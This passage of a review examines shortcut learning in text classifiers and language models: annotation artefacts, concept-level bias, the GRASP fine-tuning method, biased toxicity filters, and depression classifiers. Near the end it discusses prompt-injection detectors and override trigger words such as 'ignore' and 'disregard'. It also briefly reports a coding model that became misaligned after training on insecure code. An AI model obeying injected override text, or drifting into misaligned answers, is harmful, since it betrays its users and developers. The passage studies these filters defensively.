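One explanation is that the models memorised MultiNLI, which has been on the web for years. Another is that the remaining words indicate the label. To distinguish between these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MultiNLI's style or under instructions to avoid its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 written to avoid the cues.

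The table gives the percentage of above-chance performance that each model retained without nouns. ANLI's deliberately difficult pairs should contain fewer cues than MultiNLI's.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | New pairs, MultiNLI style | New pairs, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
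| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

No model could have memorised the new pairs, yet all eight retained more on those in MultiNLI's style. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. They retained 42% to 59% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others. This is strong evidence for shortcuts, although the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the greater length of the hypotheses without cues. In addition, a single volunteer checked most of the pairs.

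Evidence on memorisation supports the same conclusion. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of OLMo training data for the premises, and compared pairs whose premise appeared there with the other pairs. Seven of the 80 comparisons across the four open models showed a reliable difference, when about four would be expected to by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

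Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, is a partial exception. It retained almost as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI, whereas the other models retained 1.6 to 4.9 times as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI. But Grok 4.7 was tested on only 400 pairs per task, and its scores could not be corrected for any tendency to repeat one answer. Such corrections can be large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs without nouns, and correcting for this raised its retained share from 22% to 49%. On the new pairs, Grok 4.7 showed the same preference for MultiNLI's style as the other models, so reasoning evidently did not stop it from using the cues.

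These experiments show that the models can use annotation artefacts, but not how much they rely on them in intact text. When the nouns are removed, a cue such as "never" may be the best evidence left, so it is sensible to use it. On intact text, all eight models correctly labelled at least 93% of the new pairs without cues.

### Shortcuts based on concepts

An earlier study looked for correlations between labels and whole subjects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, which appeared in its final form in 2024, used GPT-3.5 to mark which reviews mention a concept such as food, music or style. For two labels, their measure of bias is

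$$(a^{+}_{\text{with}} - a^{+}_{\text{without}}) - (a^{-}_{\text{with}} - a^{-}_{\text{without}}),$$

where $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$ are the classifier's accuracies on positive and negative reviews, with or without the concept. Suppose mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 92% to 96% and lowers it on negative ones from 91% to 85%. The bias is 4 − (−6) = 10 points towards "positive", although average accuracy changes by only one point if the labels are balanced.

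DistilBERT was fine-tuned on restaurant reviews after every review that mentioned food without being positive had been removed. Its bias for food rose from −0.7 to 14.9 points. LLaMA-2 7B, fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, showed similar patterns.

Examples in a prompt had much less effect. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight labelled reviews. In the biased version, the four that mentioned the concept all had one label and the other four had the opposite label. The biased prompt changed the bias by less than 4 points from the balanced prompt for each of 12 concepts, and not always in the expected direction. For "style" in shoe reviews, the bias was 11.6 points with balanced examples and 12.6 with biased ones, so most of it must come from somewhere other than the prompt. It may not be a shortcut, because negative reviews that discuss style could be harder to classify. Editing the concept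 out of the same reviews would separate these explanations.

Zhou and colleagues also ran words closely associated with size, colour or style through a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on shoe reviews, and grouped them by the cosine similarity of their representations. Words for the same concept mostly ended up together. For example, "maroon" was near "teal". They suggest that a classifier that has learned a shortcut for some food words will also apply it to "Thai steak" because the representations are similar. This fits their finding that masking the ten words most associated with each concept reduced the bias in most cases but did not remove it.

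This work is relevant to the neighbourhood account, but it doesn't test Chew and colleagues' claim that words change neighbours, because Zhou and colleagues looked only at the fine-tuned model and did not compare biased with unbiased training. Their explanation also doesn't fit well with the result for "film", which barely moved when Chew and colleagues planted a shortcut on its close neighbour "movie". Both findings could be right if a shortcut spreads between neighbours through the classification head without the words themselves moving.

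Adding reviews to balance the labels worked better than masking. GPT-3.5 created these reviews by inserting the concept into existing reviews with the rarer label, for example by adding a sentence about a café with few choices to a complaint about a zoo. For DistilBERT, this reduced the average size of the bias from 4.9 to 2.7 points.

### Shortcuts from further training

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on single answers marked good or bad.

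Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues compared three post-training methods in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (May 2025), using Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted spurious patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one case, correct answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date and incorrect ones did not.

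On most of the document questions, supervised fine-tuning scored about 40% to 48%, and the preference methods scored about 30% to 34%. The preference methods did better on arithmetic problems. Raising the share of affected examples to 90% often reduced accuracy, but sometimes made no difference or even improved it. A method that scores higher at both levels may be better at the task rather than more robust. A version with no planted pattern would have shown how much accuracy each method lost to the shortcut.

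A later method tries to find the unwanted pattern in the weights. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, proposed it in May 2026 under the name GRASP. It needs no labels for the spurious feature:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with low-rank adaptation.
2. At each place where this changed the weights, find the strongest single pattern in the change. In mathematical terms, this is the product $uv^\top$ of the top two singular vectors of the change.
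3. Discard the trained weights and start again, subtracting that pattern from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\, v)\,uv^\top.$$

For example, if $u$ and $v$ both point along the first axis, the update sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. The model keeps what it had already learned along that pattern but cannot add to it.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first tried GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to write insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After normal fine-tuning, 4.0% of coherent responses were misaligned, compared with none after GRASP. The model still learned to write insecure code with GRASP, producing vulnerabilities in 92.3% of its code, compared with 93.9% after normal fine-tuning. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on financial advice from mostly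 right-leaning Reddit posts. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with normal fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP.

None of these tasks is classification, and GRASP may not work on the filtered reviews. It relies on the assumption that the spurious feature is present throughout the data and dominates the weight change, and that the real task is varied enough to spread over many patterns. Sentiment classification is closer to the reverse, because every review carries sentiment and only some contain "book" or "movie". In the toy model of drifting words, every update pointed along the same vector $w$, whether it came from "excellent" or "performances", so removing the strongest pattern would remove what the classifier needs.

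### Drift and neighbours in larger models

The tests on discharge summaries, damaged sentence pairs and post-training all measured the models' answers. They show that shortcuts persist in larger models, but not whether any word changed neighbours, since the answers could have been the same either way. GRASP acts on weights, and its results do not show where words moved either.

The closest evidence comes from research on factual recall, not classification. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on facts that were new to them (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, April 2026). The models then began to give wrong answers about other facts they had previously recalled correctly. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts left out of training fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak.

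To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught this model the countries of invented places. Some names, such as "Bergadena", combined pieces of real place names, while others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by about 4. Names that mixed the two types gave a graded result with 10,000 facts:

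| Type of name | Average cosine similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The closer the new names were to real cities, the more errors they caused. Neighbourhoods before fine-tuning therefore predicted which training data would cause errors. Neither Chew and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested whether this holds for spurious words.

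Kaplan and colleagues also measured how far the real places moved in the model's middle layer. They defined drift as one minus the cosine similarity between a place's vectors before and after training, the same distance that NFL's output penalty uses. Drift reached about 11% with realistic names and 5% with codes. A second measure was the average absolute change in similarity between pairs of places. It was about 0.07 after standard fine-tuning on realistic names, so the places had also changed position relative to one another.

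Self-distillation prevented most of this. Here, it penalized changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier copy of the model (the teacher). Drift stayed near 5%, the average change between pairs was about 0.02, and the model still learned the new facts. In the main experiment, accuracy on the known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

This supports the general idea behind NFL, that limiting drift can prevent errors, in a model more than ten times the size of RoBERTa. But the real places moved slightly away from the invented ones, whereas Chew and colleagues found that spurious words moved towards genuine ones. The errors also came from damage to old knowledge, while a classifier with a shortcut has learned something new that it should have ignored.

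The choice of penalty also mattered. Final accuracy on the known facts was 90.8% with self-distillation, 83.4% with low-rank adaptation, 80.9% with a penalty that pulled the weights towards an earlier version of the model, much as NFL-CP does, and 78.0% with standard fine-tuning. On the filtered reviews, however, the weight penalty did better than the penalty on token vectors. Kaplan and colleagues penalised output probabilities instead of vectors, so the two comparisons do not directly conflict.

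Using self-distillation against shortcuts would need a teacher that has not already learned them. Kaplan and colleagues trained their teacher for one pass on facts the model already knew, before introducing any unknown facts. A teacher trained for one pass on filtered reviews might already have learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a bad review, and distillation would then preserve that shortcut.

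### Generative classifiers

A different remedy changes what the classifier learns to predict. A generative classifier estimates the probability of a text given each label, rather than of a label given the text, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (December 2025) built a generative text classifier from a small language model. They put a label token before each training text and trained the model to predict every following token. To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each label token and chose the label that made the text more probable.

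Once a shortcut has produced the right label, an ordinary classifier has little left to learn from a text, but the generative model still has to predict the other words. Li and colleagues confirmed that training updates from comments that fit the shortcut soon became small in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one.

On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative classifier and 53.3% for standard training. Standard training reached only 35.7% when it used the same architecture as the generative classifier. However, the generative classifier's average accuracy was only 79.8%, about 11 points lower than with standard training and worse than labelling every comment non-toxic.

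The decision rule may explain much of this. Choosing the label under which the text is more probable treats both labels as equally common, although only about 11% of the comments are toxic. If a comment is 4.5 times as probable under "toxic" as under "non-toxic", its probability of being toxic is 82% with equal priors but about 36% with the true proportions. The classifier will therefore flag more comments, and Marchenko and Somov found that this alone can raise worst-group accuracy. An ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments reached 58.1% on the worst group and 90.1% on average, so the generative advantage over it was only 3.3 points.

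All these models were trained from scratch and had fewer than 100 million parameters, so the results don't show how a large pretrained model would perform as a generative classifier.

### Correcting predictions at test time

Users often cannot retrain the model they use, but they can still apply Matton and colleagues' counterfactual test-time augmentation, which changes only the input. It rewrites the text once for each possible value of the shortcut, runs the model on every version and averages the predictions. If the shortcut is gender, for example, it runs the model on one version of a biography about a man and one about a woman.

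In their theory, a shortcut with value $s$ adds a constant $\lambda(s)$ to the log-odds that the genuine content would give. If 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women, the constant is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for a man and −2.94 for a woman. For a biography whose genuine content gives a 73% chance of "attorney", the model's answer is then about 98% for the male version and 13% for the female one. The average, 55%, is too close to 50%, but it's the same whichever version the user started with. Averaging also ranks biographies correctly by how likely their subjects are to be attorneys.

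Matton and colleagues fine-tuned the six models on data with shortcuts of this strength and reversed the correlation in the test data. The table gives the average AUROC for models trained to predict only the label.

| Task | Unedited text | Average over edits | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading mathematics | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Attorney or paralegal | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

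Without fine-tuning, averaging raised the score for grading mathematics from 0.113 to 0.609. The gain for occupations was small, from 0.762 to 0.792, because the models already relied less on gender.

The method requires the user to know the shortcut and its possible values, and to have a reliable way to edit the text. Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to change the gender in biographies. A shortcut based on house style or on the overlap between two sentences would be much harder to edit out.

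Sakib and colleagues' correction does not require knowing the shortcut. It measures how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" at each layer before it answers. If an early preference grows in later layers, the method strengthens it. If an early "yes" does not grow, the method pushes the answer towards "no". In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. Changing the gender word still altered the answer for hypertension in 38.0% of cases, compared with 53.5% before the correction.

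## Shortcuts in deployed classifiers and what robustness requires

Researchers built most of the classifiers described so far for their own experiments. Among deployed systems, shortcuts are best documented in toxicity filters, which websites use to remove comments or to decide which ones a moderator should read. An outside auditor can usually only send texts to such a filter and record its scores. These scores are enough to identify which texts the filter gets wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of why.

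### Identity terms in toxicity filters

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched a toxicity filter called Perspective API in 2017. It scores a short text from 0 to 1, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw's early classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, looked for the cause in the training data of one of Jigsaw's research models, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set, the word's bias ratio was about 0.58. This is well below the ratio of 1 that Chew and colleagues planted, but six times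 the toxicity rate for all comments.

To correct the imbalance, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms and were almost certainly harmless. They chose how many to add for each term so that comments containing it were toxic about as often as other comments of similar length. They trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead. The test set had 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I hate all" followed by the name of a group.

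For each term, Dixon and colleagues compared the share of harmless sentences wrongly flagged with the share for all terms together. These differences added up to 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the corrected model. With about 50 terms, the sum for one model could not exceed 50, so the figures probably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average difference fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The control makes this better evidence of cause than most audits provide, but only people who can change the training data can run such an experiment.

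In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) then compared the first version of the toxicity classifier in Perspective, the public service, with version 6, which Jigsaw had trained with this kind of correction. The table gives the probability that a toxic template sentence about another group scores higher than a harmless one containing the term.

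| Term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the first version did worse than chance for "homosexual". Results on real comments were less encouraging. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million real comments, which are the source of the CivilComments benchmark, and had people mark which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of them. Version 6 was better for most identities on comments of under 100 characters, but its results had changed much less on comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added most of the new data to short comments, where the imbalance was largest. It had added none for groups such as "black" and "Asian", and results for those groups did not improve.

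### Dialect and biased labels

Some toxicity filters use a writer's dialect as a shortcut. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets, and that classifiers trained on those datasets learned the correlation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 review, reports that these classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets, in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. The problem persisted in 2024, when *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reported bias in most of the tools tested, which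 included Perspective.

The labels are partly at fault. When Sap and colleagues told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In the experiment with "movie" and "book", the test labels were correct, so testing exposed the errors. But if the same kind of annotators label the training and test data, a classifier that repeats their mistakes will look accurate.

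Developers can still try to remove the dialect signal. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while making the dialect harder to recover from its representations. This substantially reduced false positives on text in the dialect and had little effect on overall performance.

### An audit of five commercial services

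In the largest recent audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. The table gives two of the error rates. ToxiGen, unlike Civil Comments, consists of machine-written statements whose hatefulness is mostly implicit.

| Service | Harmless texts flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen |
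|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's 33.2% conflicts with its published accuracy on the same data, which implies about 54%. Perspective did well on comments that Jigsaw itself had published but missed three-quarters of the implicit hate, so testing it on a single dataset would have been very misleading.

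Error rates alone cannot show which words affect the score, so Hartmann and colleagues also replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. "Gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service appeared the least biased in this test.

The two tests gave different results for Google's classifier. It had wrongly flagged a very large share of harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping the identity term barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that it was reacting to related words such as "Islam". A high error rate on texts about a group is therefore a reason to suspect the group's name, but it doesn't show that the name causes the errors.

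In a third test, the researchers used SHAP, which hides words in many combinations to estimate how much each one contributes to the score. Identity terms were among the largest contributors to false alarms. Because of the cost, they analysed only misclassified texts, so the test cannot show whether the same words mattered less when the services classified texts correctly. Two of the researchers also read 928 false alarms and attributed 27% of Microsoft's, but only 6% of Perspective's, to the mere mention of a group in a neutral sentence.

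All three tests use only the service's inputs and outputs, so they can show that a word changes the score, as UNMASK's edits do, but not whether the word's representation has moved or the final layer weights it badly. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of access limited what they could learn about why the services failed.

### The end of Perspective and its successors

According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026, then close it, and will not directly help customers move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review of 241 papers that used or studied Perspective describes its disparities as "measurable but not explicable". Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether false alarms on a dialect came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

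Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An audit of such a service describes the version running at the time.

Perspective's errors may outlast the tool itself. Developers used it to filter toxic text out of language models' pretraining data, and they will also have removed some harmless text by and about the groups it over-flagged. NFL would preserve any flaws this caused in the pretrained model.

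Many platforms are replacing such filters with language models that receive the moderation policy as written instructions. In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted communities sometimes use with pride or affection. At least five community members had judged each post. No system agreed reliably with their judgements, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

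The comparison is rough because some of the moderation systems cannot directly classify whether a slur is derogatory. Chance and Chang counted any warning from Llama Guard 3 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, so a post flagged for sexual content would count as a misclassified slur. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also fairly old. The errors resemble those of earlier classifiers, but the study does not show that they have the same cause.

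### Depression classifiers and the interviewer's questions

A study of clinical interviews came closer to identifying what a classifier had used. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, an animated character called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, interviews volunteers about their lives. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) explains that Ellie draws on a fixed set of 191 prompts, which is meant to keep the interviewer's influence constant. Researchers have used the transcripts for years to train depression classifiers.

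In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of classifier, with one version of each using only the participant's answers and another using only Ellie's prompts. The table gives their F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed cases, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. A perfect classifier would score 1.

| Classifier | Participant's answers only | Ellie's prompts only |
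|---|---|---|
| BERT-based model for long texts | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The evaluation set had only 35 people, so the differences are less impressive than they look. The scores are consistent with 26 and 30 correct classifications for the first model, and 30 and 31 for the second. Surprisingly, a classifier could do this well without any words from the person it was assessing.

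Burdisso and colleagues then compared the two halves of Ellie's prompts to find where the information was. The BERT-based model still scored 0.84 with only the second half, but 0.60 with only the first. In the second half, Ellie asks about past mental health problems, and participants who report a diagnosis of depression get follow-up questions, such as how long ago it was, so the presence of these questions indicates the diagnosis.

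This correlation makes sense because a past diagnosis is relevant to present depression. But the classifier had learned Ellie's reactions rather than how depressed people speak, so it would probably fail with an interviewer who followed a different script. Burdisso and colleagues did not test this on other interviews, and their models were research systems that were not in clinical use.

The problem is whose words the classifier reads, so looking at the neighbours of single words would probably have missed it. If "diagnosed" moved towards words about depression, most annotators would call the change correct.

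### False alarms in safety filters

Companies also use classifiers to screen what people send to a language model. One target is prompt injection, text meant to make the model ignore its developer's instructions. Words such as "ignore" are common in these attacks, but people also use them in harmless requests.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test of such false alarms. The researchers found words that were much more frequent in known attacks than in ordinary requests, then had language models write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these trigger words, with 113 sentences for each number of trigger words.

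*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, the most affected of several current filters, flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0 to 4 and Llama Guard 4 from 0 to 3. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, the filter the paper introduces, flagged none. The increase suggests that the trigger words add to the score, though sentences with three of them may also be odd in other ways. Testing matching versions without the trigger words would have settled this. A filter that never flags anything would also have no false alarms, so false alarms have to be read together with the share of attacks caught.

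The cause is easier to see in a linear detector, because anyone can read its weights. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" had large weights towards "injection". Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. The share in everyday use is probably lower, because the researchers had selected difficult cases. When one user asked for help writing instructions to protect a legal research tool from hijacking, the detector gave the request an 85% probability of being an attack. Two other detectors in the study also raised false alarms, but the linear model's weights cannot explain theirs.

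Deleting the trigger words would be a poor remedy, for the same reason as masking "not" in film reviews.

### How official frameworks define robustness

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. It takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723. The definition in the AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 is stricter because it covers any circumstances. That standard defines trustworthiness more broadly, as the ability to verifiably meet stakeholders' expectations.

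These definitions cover shortcut failures but leave the developer to decide which circumstances to test. A depression classifier should be tested with a different interviewer, and a toxicity filter should be tested on harmless comments that name the groups people often attack. Because the definitions concern maintaining a level of performance, a classifier that is equally bad everywhere would satisfy them, so robustness is useful only together with accuracy.

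Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It describes robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and treats attempts by outsiders to manipulate the system as a cybersecurity matter. The table shows which requirement best fits each of three kinds of failure.

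| Failure | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut fails on ordinary new texts | Valid and reliable | Article 15, accuracy and robustness |
| Someone designs a text to cause an error | Secure and resilient | Article 15, cybersecurity |
| Errors fall mainly on one group of people | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Article 10, on data and bias |

The filter fails on "I am a gay man" even though the person writing it isn't trying to make it fail. The same weakness can also cause failures under adversarial attack, but testing only against deliberate attacks could miss failures on ordinary text.

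These EU requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date. High-risk systems that form part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. A depression classifier sold as a medical device could fall into the second group, but an ordinary comment filter does not obviously belong in either.

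### When a shortcut becomes a matter of fairness

A classifier that marks down reviews containing "movie" is unreliable but hardly unfair to anyone. A toxicity classifier that scores comments too highly because they contain "gay" affects people who discuss their own lives. Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, people who write "gay" lose their comments. If moderators review the highest scores first and publish harmless comments as they go, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and others wait. If the site publishes all reviewed comments together, the biased scores may harm nobody.

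A robust classifier can also be unfair. Suppose annotators consistently mislabel a dialect as offensive, and a classifier reproduces their labels equally well on every website. Its measured performance doesn't drop from one site to another, so it meets the definition of robustness even though it wrongly flags the dialect's speakers on all of them. Finding this fault requires better labels, preferably from people who know the dialect.

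It also requires information about which groups the texts concern or who wrote them, which can be sensitive personal data. The 2026 amendments widen the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### What a neighbourhood check could add to an audit

Audits usually begin with a list of terms to test. Dixon and colleagues chose 51 identity terms by hand, and the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues used 34 pairs. A neighbourhood check can search the whole vocabulary and flag words that nobody thought to test, as it did with "Canada" in the Jigsaw comments. Many of the flagged words would be false alarms, so an auditor would still need to run an editing test on each one.

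The check could also help show when an association arose. If "gay" has ordinary neighbours in the pretrained model but insults as neighbours after fine-tuning, the toxicity data are the likely source. If its neighbours were already insults in the pretrained model, the developer needs to look there. This would answer part of the question that outsiders could never settle for Perspective, but not whether the annotators or the choice of comments caused the association.

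Neighbourhood analysis requires much more access than an ordinary audit. Comparing neighbours requires the word vectors from both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, and the spurious score also requires the classifier's probabilities for single words. Finding the nearest training examples requires the training texts and their labels. A commercial service that returns only scores provides none of the vectors or texts. Hartmann and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms but does not cover an outside provider such as Jigsaw.

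Open models are a better place to start. Meta and Google have released the weights of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and Chance and Chang paired each with the general-purpose model from its family. An auditor could compare the neighbours of identity words in each pair. The procedure would need some changes, because Chew and colleagues designed it for an encoder with a classification head, whereas these filters are generative models that take a written policy as input along with the text. An auditor would also learn little about reclaimed slurs this way, because their meaning depends on who is speaking.

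Passing the check would not certify that a classifier is robust. Official definitions of robustness concern performance, while the check measures representations, and a classifier trained with NFL-F still relied on planted words whose representations had not moved. The check could also miss a classifier's reliance on a dialect or an interviewer's follow-up questions, and there is no agreed passing score. It would need repeating after each retraining, which is possible only if the provider announces the retraining.
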